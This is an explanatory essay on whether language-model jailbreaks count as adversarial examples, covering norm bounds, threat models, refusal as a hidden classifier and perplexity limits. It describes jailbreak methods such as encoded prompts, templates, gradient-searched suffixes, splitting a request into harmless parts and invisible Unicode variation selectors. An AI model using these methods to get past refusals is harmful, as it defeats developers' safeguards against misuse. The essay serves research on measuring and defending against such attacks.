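# Are Jailbreaks Adversarial Examples? What the Comparison Explains and Where It Misleads

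## Adversarial examples, aligned language models and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker builds to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. The classic case is a photograph altered with noise too faint for a person to notice, which causes image-labeling software to switch from the right label to a wrong one. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce material its developer trained it to refuse.

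Researchers had studied adversarial examples in neural networks for about a decade when jailbreaks appeared, and since 2023 many of them have treated jailbreaks as a kind of adversarial example. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), a paper on what happens inside language models under attack, calls jailbreaks the "adversarial examples" of safety-trained models. If that is right, ten years of results about images also apply to chatbots, including some discouraging ones about defenses. But people may be using definitions and tests that do not fit jailbreaks if the comparison is wrong or only partly right.

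### Fooling an image classifier

An image classifier maps pixels to labels. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, measures 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It scores each category and returns the one with the highest score as the label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which is large when the correct label gets a low score.

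*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a real example with a small change chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, so that the model returns a wrong answer with high confidence. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the paper's picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice.

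"Small" needs a number. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker move every value by at most 8 of those units, or 8/255 of the range (about 3%). A value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Such a limit is a perturbation budget. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker's problem, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is then

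$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single value. The solution is the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while moving no value by more than $\epsilon$.

A high loss alone does not make an attack successful. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as a success when the label with the highest score for $x+\delta$ differs from $y$ and $\delta$ lies inside the permitted set. Researchers typically choose that set so that no perturbation in it changes the image's true label. This choice lets them score an attack without inspecting the altered image, because a picture of a cat altered by 8/255 is still a picture of a cat and any other label is an error.

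Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of why such slight changes can matter, using a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. Each shift is tiny, but their effects all add in the same direction, so with thousands of inputs the total can change a lot.

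The attacker finds the right direction in a real network by using the gradient, a list with one number per color value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, raising or lowering every value by the full $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this method was designed for speed, not to find the best possible attack.

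Projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues settled on, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every color value a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has left the budget, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
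5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, they trained against an attack that took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Without the random start, a pixel value of 120 that the gradient always pushes upward would go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stay there. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times on the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better.

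The same procedure serves as a defense. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. Defended networks have since improved, but they still lose accuracy under attack. On the RobustBench leaderboard, as of April 2026, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255, while the top-ranked defended network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

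That last figure is an upper bound, because it comes from running attacks and a better attack can lower it. Computing the exact accuracy under the worst permitted change is intractable in general. A stronger attack lowered the score of the entry ranked second from 75.28% to 73.10%. Defended models are also less accurate on clean images, by more than a reader would guess from the top of the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the defended models were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

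All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. This distinction is part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Access measurably affects how well an attack works. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step attack that used its own gradients. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the resulting images on the original, it kept 64.2%. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on, and transfer is one way for an attacker without the target's weights to use gradients.

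### Language models, safety training and refusal

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product of single-token probabilities, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

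$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Each token depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written, so a reply that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing will probably comply.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the resulting model is a poor assistant. The model does not reliably follow instructions, because internet text contains few examples of an instruction followed by its answer, and it reproduces the bias and profanity in its training text.

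A second phase of training deals with both. *SPIRIT* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks of speech models, describes the usual sequence. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good replies, and then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. A later method, direct preference optimization, learns from the same sort of comparisons in a simpler way. Researchers call the result an aligned model. The word has broader meanings elsewhere, but Zou and colleagues say explicitly that they use it in the narrow sense of ensuring that a model does not generate harmful content.

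Models learn to refuse in this second phase. Developers include requests for, say, help with a crime, and train the model to decline them. When a later prompt resembles those requests, the model is very likely to begin a refusal. This is a learned tendency, and the model contains no list of forbidden questions. Many companies also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak in the strict sense defeats the model's own training, but someone attacking a commercial product may have to get past the filters too.

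### Jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mild request: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, both refused to answer. Both answered after the researchers rewrote the prompt, for one model by adding instructions about how the reply should begin and for the other by putting the question into an encoding that the model could read.

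They define a jailbreak attack as one that takes a prompt $P$ asking for something the model was trained to avoid, and submits a modified prompt $P'$ to try to get an on-topic response to $P$. The attacker had black-box access through a chat window and could not change the developer's standing instructions or the earlier messages. The attacker could adjust $P'$ after seeing the model's responses to previous attempts, though most of their attacks worked without that.

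Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the same idea in a form that sits well beside the image formula. An attacker applies a transformation $T$ to a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$, the aligned model $M$ produces a reply to the result, and the attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P_{\text{harm}})),\; P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true}.$$

The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, compares the reply with the original request. It is not given the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Unlike in the image case, the formula does not limit how far $T$ may depart from the original, and a judge's verdict replaces the correct label.

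The transformations vary widely. Some of the attacks in the survey use gradients or the model's output probabilities to choose tokens. Others shuffle the text, use a second language model to rewrite the prompt, lead up to the request over several turns, or rely on persuasion and role-play that a person devised. Most need only black-box access. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but Xu and colleagues still describe language models as highly susceptible.

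Carlini and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the developer's restrictions, from prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material, such as an email, that a model then processes for an honest user. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in his post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people often use the term when they mean jailbreaking.

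### How the two subjects met

Before 2023 the study of jailbreaks consisted largely of anecdotes. People talked chatbots into misbehaving and posted the results, and Carlini and colleagues noted that this was hard to study scientifically. Researchers working on adversarial examples already had threat models and optimization methods, and they routinely measured the worst case. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues proposed joining the two fields by asking whether aligned networks are "adversarially aligned", meaning whether a model that behaves well with ordinary users still does so on the worst input an attacker can construct. They defined an adversarial example more broadly than image researchers had, as any input designed to make a network perform some incorrect behavior. They could not answer the question for text-only models because the automated attacks available to them were too weak. Later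 that year Zou and colleagues concluded that "Aligned LLMs are not adversarially aligned", because their automatically generated strings of tokens worked across many requests and on several companies' chatbots.

Wei and colleagues (2023), however, saw a key distinction between adversarial examples, which make a model err, and jailbreaks, which draw out something the model can do but was trained to withhold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy places evasion, the security term for attacks with adversarial examples, under predictive AI, and prompt injection and misuse under generative AI. This classification is weak evidence about how the attacks work.

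Part of the trouble is that "jailbreaks are adversarial examples" can mean several things, and some of them could be true while others are false. Attackers might succeed with methods borrowed from image research even if the underlying weakness had nothing in common with the one in image classifiers. It helps to take four questions separately:

1. Do jailbreaks meet the definition of an adversarial example? The narrow sense calls for a small change and a true label that stays the same, and a request to a chatbot comes with neither a natural measure of smallness nor a single correct reply.
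2. Do they have the same cause? Wei and colleagues blame conflicts between training goals and gaps in what safety training covers, neither of which an image classifier obviously has.
3. Do the same attack methods work? Projected gradient descent nudges each color value by a small amount, and there is no such thing as nudging a word by 8/255.
4. Do the same lessons about testing defenses hold? Croce and colleagues recount that many image defenses merely made the usual attacks fail, and that new attacks designed for those particular defenses then broke them.

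## Whether a jailbreak meets the definition of an adversarial example

Researchers use "adversarial example" in a narrow sense and a broad one, and whether a jailbreak qualifies depends heavily on which sense is used. In the conditions for the narrow sense, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one. The true label, $h(x)$, is the one a careful person would give the input, and $f(x)$ is the label the model returns. The distance between the two inputs, $d(x, x')$, could be, for example, the largest change to any color value in an image.

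In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to cause incorrect behavior, and it need not be a modified version of an original input. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the incorrect behavior was toxic text. Their attack succeeded when a function called isToxic returned "true" for $M(X)$, the model's reply to a prompt $X$. For a model that picks its words partly at random, they proposed checking whether the probability of a toxic reply exceeds a chosen threshold. Replacing isToxic with a general test, "Bad", extends the condition to other kinds of harm.

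| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An input the model handles correctly: $f(x) = h(x)$ | None needed |
| Size of the change | $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$ | No limit |
| True label | $h(x') = h(x)$ | Not used |
| Success | $f(x') \ne h(x')$ | $\text{Bad}(M(X)) = \text{true}$ |

### The narrow definition and the stop sign

The stop-sign attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 meets three of the four conditions if we take "refuse" as the request's true label, since that is what the developer wanted. GPT-4 refused the plain request, so the attack starts from a correctly handled input. The rewritten prompt still asks for help cutting down a stop sign, so the true label is unchanged. GPT-4 answered it, which is the wrong output.

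Jailbreaks are hard to fit to the definition because they can change the input so much that a reader would easily notice. One kind of rewrite in the paper surrounds the eleven-word question with four rules about wording and then repeats all four. Another encodes the whole question, leaving almost none of its characters unchanged.

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes is useful because it guarantees that an image keeps its true label. Limiting the number of changed words would not guarantee this for text. Changing "stop sign" to "dead tree" replaces only two words but makes the request harmless, while encoding the request changes nearly all of its text but keeps its meaning. Carlini and colleagues limited their text attacks to 30 tokens but did not try to keep those tokens meaningful, so their limit restricted the attacker without guaranteeing that the true label stayed the same.

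### The broad definition and what it buys

Jailbreaks meet the broad definition almost by stipulation. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that aligned models are supposed to handle many different tasks, so they counted inputs that cause harmful behavior as well as inputs that cause a misclassification. A prompt that gets harmful text out of a chatbot therefore satisfies the definition, and they describe a jailbreak of ChatGPT as a user's adversarial example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, still treats jailbreaking as the form that adversarial examples take in language models.

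Very little follows from calling a jailbreak an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the results about images depend on the narrow conditions. Projected gradient descent requires a perturbation budget to project back into, and automatic scoring requires that the true label stay the same. Meeting the broad definition doesn't show that either method carries over to jailbreaks.

NIST uses both senses in one document. Its glossary covers any modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior", which seems to include jailbreaks, but its chapter on predictive AI describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample, for instance by some measure of distance. NIST also separates the two kinds of attack by the attacker's goal. It lists attacks with adversarial examples as "integrity violations", in which the attacker forces a system to perform badly at its intended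 task, and jailbreaks as "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner placed on the system.

Someone who alters a photograph to fool image software usually wants to deceive the people who rely on that software, and a visible change could give the attack away. A jailbreaker is the person who reads the model's reply, so this reason for requiring small changes mostly disappears. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that a malicious user has no need for stealth.

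### Errors and withheld capabilities

Wei and colleagues object that jailbreaks elicit unsafe capabilities instead of causing errors. They also make the smaller points that attackers can build jailbreaks in an "input-agnostic" way, meaning that one construction works for many requests, and that people can usually read and understand the result.

These last two differences are matters of degree. Many jailbreaks are templates. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and the attacker applies each one by inserting a request into a fixed template, sometimes after encoding it. But Wei and colleagues claimed a contrast only with "much of" the earlier literature, and NIST notes that attacks on predictive systems can also be universal. Readability separates jailbreaks from adversarial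 examples even less clearly. Of those 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers to disguise the input and output, and the token strings that Zou and colleagues generated in 2023 look like gibberish.

The point about capabilities is more serious. A classifier that calls a cat "guacamole" is wrong, but a chatbot that lists tools for cutting down a sign may be right, and the list's accuracy is what makes it useful to a vandal. Wei and colleagues did not grade the replies they obtained for accuracy, but they remark that the replies often seemed informative and accurate. The title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* makes a similar claim about much newer models.

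Two further facts, both from Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support the distinction. First, an attacker cannot extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it, whereas an image classifier that has learned nothing makes errors even without an attack. Second, an attacker who can retrain an image classifier can trivially succeed by training it to be inaccurate. Retraining a chatbot to stop refusing is a real attack, because the retrained model must still contain the knowledge the attacker wants.

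Still, the line between errors and capabilities is not clean. One behavior that developers train models to avoid, according to Wei and colleagues, is making up personal details about themselves, which is an ordinary falsehood. The toxic words that Carlini and colleagues tried to elicit are neither false nor much of a capability. Whether a reply is an error also depends on the standard. A good answer to the stop-sign question contains no error if the standard is accuracy, but answering at all was an error if the standard is what the developer trained the model to do. The objection therefore shows that a jailbreak need not make a model produce a false statement, but it leaves open whether the model was wrong to reply.

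### Rules about inputs and rules about outputs

Rando and colleagues trace the missing perturbation budget to something more basic, namely what the model is supposed to guarantee. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the 2023 paper that proposed joining the two fields, so they are criticizing a comparison that they helped to popularize. Put formally, the requirements are

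$$f(x) = h(x) \ \text{ for every image } x, \qquad\qquad \text{Bad}(M(x)) = \text{false} \ \text{ for every prompt } x.$$

For an image classifier, the correct label depends on the input. "Dog" is correct for a picture of a dog, so an attacker who replaced a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and got the label "dog" would have achieved nothing. Researchers therefore needed a way to establish that an altered picture still showed a cat, and they used a limit on the change as a convenient proxy. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues argue, certain text should never appear, whatever the user typed, so the prompt's distance from any other prompt doesn't matter.

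Limiting how much an attacker may change a prompt would serve no purpose for jailbreaks. This is a better explanation than carelessness for why jailbreak researchers let attackers write whatever they like. But security against small changes was necessary, though not sufficient, for a secure image classifier, and it let researchers compare attacks and defenses on equal terms. Jailbreak researchers, who allow any prompt, have no agreed problem of that sort.

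These definitions also leave it unclear what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who types "please repeat [harmful text]". If the model complies, the attack has succeeded under the broad definition, because the output contains harmful text. But the user has learned nothing, and the test has revealed no interesting weakness. The formula of Xu and colleagues, which compares the reply with an original harmful request, does not obviously exclude this case either. It allows any transformation of the request, including one that pastes the answer into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it.

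One could fix the definition by requiring the reply to contain something the attacker did not supply. This works for dangerous instructions, where the harm lies in the information, but it works badly for slurs and abuse, where a company may object to its chatbot producing the words at all, even if it only repeats them. The requirement also brings the elicited capability that Wei and colleagues emphasized back into the definition.

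The rule also may not be able to ignore the input. The stop-sign question could come from a vandal or from a road crew replacing a sign, and the same list of tools would be harmful help to the vandal and ordinary help to the crew. Rando and colleagues call safety properties "context-dependent" elsewhere in their paper. Ignoring the input seems right for a small set of material, such as working instructions for a weapon, that a developer would withhold from nearly everyone. For the many requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why, the rule has to mention the input.

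### Would a rule about outputs be easier to enforce?

Defending against jailbreaks might be easier than defending an image classifier if some outputs are forbidden whatever the input. Rando and colleagues report this view among the objections to their own position. An image classifier must still label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" while never giving that label to cats, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid giving instructions for building explosives. A chatbot can meet that requirement by refusing every request, but no constant answer works for an image classifier. However, a chatbot that refuses everything is useless, and once developers want it to help with chemistry homework, whether it should refuse depends on the input again.

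They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and in particular that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless ones. Someone who was refused help with the stop sign could ask what sign posts are made of, and later which tools cut steel. No sensible test would flag either answer as harmful. If $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are the parts, then $\text{Bad}(M(q_i))$ is false for each, but the attacker still gets what they originally asked for.

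This reply weakens the comparison more than Rando and colleagues claim. No single prompt in such an attack is an adversarial example in either sense, because the model responds correctly to each. The attacker combines the responses outside the model, and any fault lies in that combination. Image classifiers have no real counterpart to this, because an attacker who wants one wrong label has no use for a collection of correct ones.

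Some researchers also hope to find the internal activity that precedes harmful output and block it whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues are doubtful about this too. Researchers once thought they could detect adversarial images by similar means, but newer attacks got past the detectors.

In the rest of their paper, they argue that security research on language models, including work on jailbreaks, now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were. They use six research areas as evidence. Jailbreaks exhibit six of the seven difficulties they list. The exception is deciding where one piece of training data ends and another begins, which matters for privacy research but hardly matters for jailbreaks.

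Rando and colleagues consider three more objections. One, which bears directly on the definition, is that the field may at last be working on the right problem. Small changes to images were always a simplification, and researchers could have adopted a similar one for chatbots, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. They mostly chose to study unrestricted attackers instead. Rando and colleagues accept that this is worthwhile when the aim is to expose a real danger, but think that scientific understanding needs narrower problems with formal definitions. Researchers could still impose a narrow definition on jailbreaks, but a limit on length would only make attacks comparable. It would not guarantee that the true label stays the same, which the 8/255 limit does for a picture of a cat.

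The other two objections are that layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough without a full solution, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that complicated, secret safeguards are difficult for outsiders to test, and that a model can improve against typical attacks while remaining vulnerable to the worst one. The second answer matters for defending the comparison, because adversarial examples are designed to test the worst case.

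### Refusal as a hidden classifier

The most promising way to reconcile the definitions is to look for a classifier inside the chatbot. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment embeds a classifier in the model that determines whether it refuses or complies. Experiments in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provide some support for this, tracing refusal in a range of open chat models to a single direction in each model's internal activity.

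*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. Let $z = 1$ if a prompt is safe and $z = 0$ if it is harmful, and let $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ be the probability that the aligned model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ when the prompt has label $z$. An observer with no prior leaning toward either label can then work backwards from the reply:

$$p(z = 1 \mid x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z=1)}{\pi(y \mid x, z=0) + \pi(y \mid x, z=1)}.$$

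Suppose a certain helpful reply has probability 0.60 if the prompt is safe and 0.02 if it is harmful. An observer who sees that reply should conclude that the prompt is safe with probability 0.60/0.62, or about 97%. In this sense, the model's choice of reply reveals how it classifies the prompt. The paper also proves that, for alignment methods that meet a condition it calls alignment consistency, a classifier built from these probabilities labels every prompt correctly. That theorem describes the optimum of training, which real models evidently don't reach, since they didn't refuse the stop-sign rewrites.

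With a classifier to aim at, the narrow definition becomes usable again. Write $c(P)$ for the model's decision on a prompt, either "refuse" or "comply". The attacker starts from a request $P$ that the model correctly refuses and looks for a $P'$ such that

$$\text{intent}(P') = \text{intent}(P), \qquad h(P') = \text{refuse}, \qquad c(P') = \text{comply}.$$

This definition differs from the image version only in requiring the same intent instead of a small distance. Attacks of this kind are older than the work on altered photographs. Rando and colleagues mention getting a spam message classified as safe among the field's early problems. Spammers can rewrite a message as heavily as they like to get it past a filter, as long as it still advertises the product. The stop-sign case is the same kind of evasion, because the wording changes but the intent does not, and the decision flips from "refuse"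 to "comply".

This account also largely answers the objection about capabilities. A spam filter that lets an advertisement through has made an error, but that error doesn't make the advertisement any less accurate. Likewise, the hidden classifier can misjudge a prompt while the rest of the model answers it competently. A jailbreak can then be both an error and an elicited capability, because the error and the capability occur at different steps in producing the reply.

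But getting past the classifier is not yet a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues sorted outcomes into three groups: the model refused, it gave an on-topic response to the original request, or the result was unclear. The unclear group includes replies from a model that did not understand the rewritten prompt, and replies on the wrong subject, such as a recipe for bath bombs in response to a question about bombs. A two-way classifier has no place for these. The model did not refuse, and the attacker has nothing to show for it. A fuller condition for success is

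$$c(P') = \text{comply} \quad \text{and} \quad M(P') \text{ usefully answers } P.$$

A jailbreak prompt must both avoid a refusal and draw a harmful answer, which is harder than avoiding a refusal alone. A string of random letters would probably not be refused, but it wouldn't produce advice about stop signs either. A spammer needs a filter to miss the point of a message that a customer will still understand. A jailbreaker needs both results from the same network, which must fail to detect the harmful request when determining whether to refuse, then interpret it well enough to answer. An encoded prompt can do this only if the model can decode it, so a less capable model may be safer from that attack. An attack on an image classifier is complete once the label changes and requires nothing more from the classifier.

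The true label $h$ is also less settled for a jailbreak than for a photograph of a cat. People nearly always agree on what a photograph shows. Whether a chatbot should refuse the stop-sign question depends on the developer's policy, and two developers could reasonably disagree. The same prompt and reply would then be a jailbreak of one product and normal use of another.

Split requests still don't meet the definition, even with the hidden classifier, because the attacker gets the answer without causing any misclassification. If a user asks what sign posts are made of, "comply" is the correct decision, and it is also correct for the question about cutting steel.

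## Norm bounds, imperceptibility and proofs when any prompt is allowed

Image researchers who let an attacker change each color value by at most 8/255 were using a norm bound, which is a perturbation budget stated as a numerical distance. They chose it so that an image's correct label would stay the same and results would be comparable, not because it described real attackers. There is no equally convenient limit for a chatbot that accepts any prompt, and researchers have tried several replacements.

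### Why image researchers limited the size of a change

A limit on how much an image can change ensures that its label stays correct only if the limit is small enough for the images in question. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares the limit with the distance between a training image and one of the opposite class. For images that are essentially black and white, such as scanned digits, a limit of about 0.1 per pixel prevents a change of class because it can't turn a black pixel white.

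The people who popularized the norm bound meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because a point close to a labeled image inherits its label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains this aim and calls the mechanism "label propagation". Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both that critique and the 2014 paper with the panda. The hope was that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 they mostly had not.

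They tested the defense that Mądry and colleagues had built for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its norm bound. When they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, though a person could still read the digits. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights.

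Norm bounds survived this criticism because they make claims testable. If the designers of a defense claim that it withstands changes with an $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of up to 1.5, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only attacks within that limit as breaking it. An attack outside the limit may show that the defense is of little practical use, but it doesn't disprove the designers' claim. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still measures robustness this way, by plotting the share of images a model labels correctly as the permitted change grows. Croce and colleagues note that passing such a test is necessary for security but not sufficient.

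### Who the attacker has to hide from

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone could attack only with a change no human could detect, and found no convincing case. Stealth often helps an attacker, but it is rarely essential. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **An indistinguishable change to a given input.** This is the closest match to the norm bound, and the one without a convincing example.
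- **A change that preserves the content.** A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to escape copyright software, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- **Any input that looks unsuspicious.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that gets past both the cameras and guards who don't know the visitor's face.
- **Any input with the required content.** Spam is the familiar case.
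- **Any input at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

A jailbreaker has no one to hide from, and so is much like the pirate. In most experiments the attacker must get an answer to a fixed request, so the content has to stay the same. A real user can also choose which harmful question to ask, and is then closer to the spammer. Jailbreaks that anyone can spot therefore differ from the toy problem but resemble the way people attack other classifiers.

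Concealment matters again when a person or another program examines the text. A company may run a filter that rejects gibberish, which gives the attacker a reason to write prompts that look ordinary to software. In a prompt injection, an honest user might open the email and see the planted instructions. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar attack on a voice assistant, in which a television advertisement contains a hidden command that must not make the people in the room suspicious. A method that hides an attack from software may not hide it from people, and vice versa.

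### Limiting how unusual a prompt may be

The most developed replacement for the norm bound limits perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a very simple model for this, a table of how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and online discussion. The table gives $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$, the probability that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$. A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

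$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

Suppose six of the pairs have probability 1/100 and one has probability one in a billion. The product of the inverse probabilities is $10^{12} \times 10^{9} = 10^{21}$, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is 1,000. If all seven pairs had probability one in a million, the perplexity would be 1,000,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. The first window passes and the second fails, so a prompt can contain an occasional odd pair but not an unbroken run of them.

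They then rebuilt five known attacks to stay within the limit and tried them on ten open models from 2023 and 2024. The strongest attack, PRS, wraps the request in a template and improves a string of tokens by random search. Its average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%. GCG, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, stayed at 13%. The filter blocked the original versions of PRS and GCG almost completely, so testing only those versions would have made it look like an excellent defense.

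A perplexity limit lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms. The perplexity is computed from a table of counts, so it does not depend on another neural network that an attacker could fool. But unlike a norm bound, which measures how far an image is from one particular original, it measures how far a prompt is from ordinary text. A long, fluent role-play story can therefore pass even if it looks nothing like the plain request. Low perplexity also does not show that the request is still harmful, so Boreiko and colleagues need a separate judge to check this.

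### Keeping the meaning, or keeping the appearance

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the narrow definition of an adversarial example. The attack starts from a harmful request and replaces individual words with near-synonyms. It keeps a replacement only if the change moves the target model's internal activity closer to its average on 128 harmless prompts and a second language model classifies the intent as unchanged.

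The LatentBreak paper tested its attack on 159 harmful requests and 13 open models, three of which had extra training against jailbreaks. It also introduced a stricter perplexity filter, which flags a prompt if any run of ten tokens is too unusual. Earlier filters often averaged over the whole prompt, so a long, fluent template could hide a short burst of gibberish. The new filter caught most competing attacks, but it flagged LatentBreak prompts only about as often as the plain requests.

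The limit here is on meaning, as the narrow definition requires, but a language model enforces it and can make mistakes. In one example from Mura and colleagues, "teenager" becomes "young person". Most readers would accept the swap, but a young person can be an adult, and a series of such swaps could gradually turn one request into another. A defender also can't claim to withstand changes of meaning up to, say, 0.1, because no one has a trusted scale for measuring them.

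*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is literally imperceptible. It uses variation selectors, 256 special Unicode characters that modify the character before them, for example by turning a plain check mark into a colored one. After an ordinary letter they have no visible effect, but a language model still receives them as tokens. Gao and colleagues added 800 of these characters to each request, or 1,200 for one of the models, and searched for sequences that made the model start its reply agreeably. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, 98% against Llama 2 7B and 80% against Llama 3.1 8B. Random sequences of the same characters succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time.

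A person looking at the screen sees exactly the original request, so the true label cannot have changed. The model receives a very different input, because most of these characters take up three or four tokens each, and 800 of them add roughly 3,000 tokens to a one-line question. A limit of 8/255 keeps an image close to the original for both the viewer and the network, but in text, closeness for the reader does not guarantee closeness for the model. A program that checks character codes could easily remove variation selectors, so this trick is more useful for deceiving people than for deceiving software. Gao and colleagues report that it also works for prompt injection, where there may be a human reader to deceive.

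### What a failed attack shows

Without an agreed limit, it becomes harder to interpret an attack that fails. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for a model $f$ on an input $x$ as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the output changes. Computing $\delta^*$ exactly is usually intractable, so researchers bound it instead. A bad input found by an attack gives a lower bound, and a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed, gives an upper bound.

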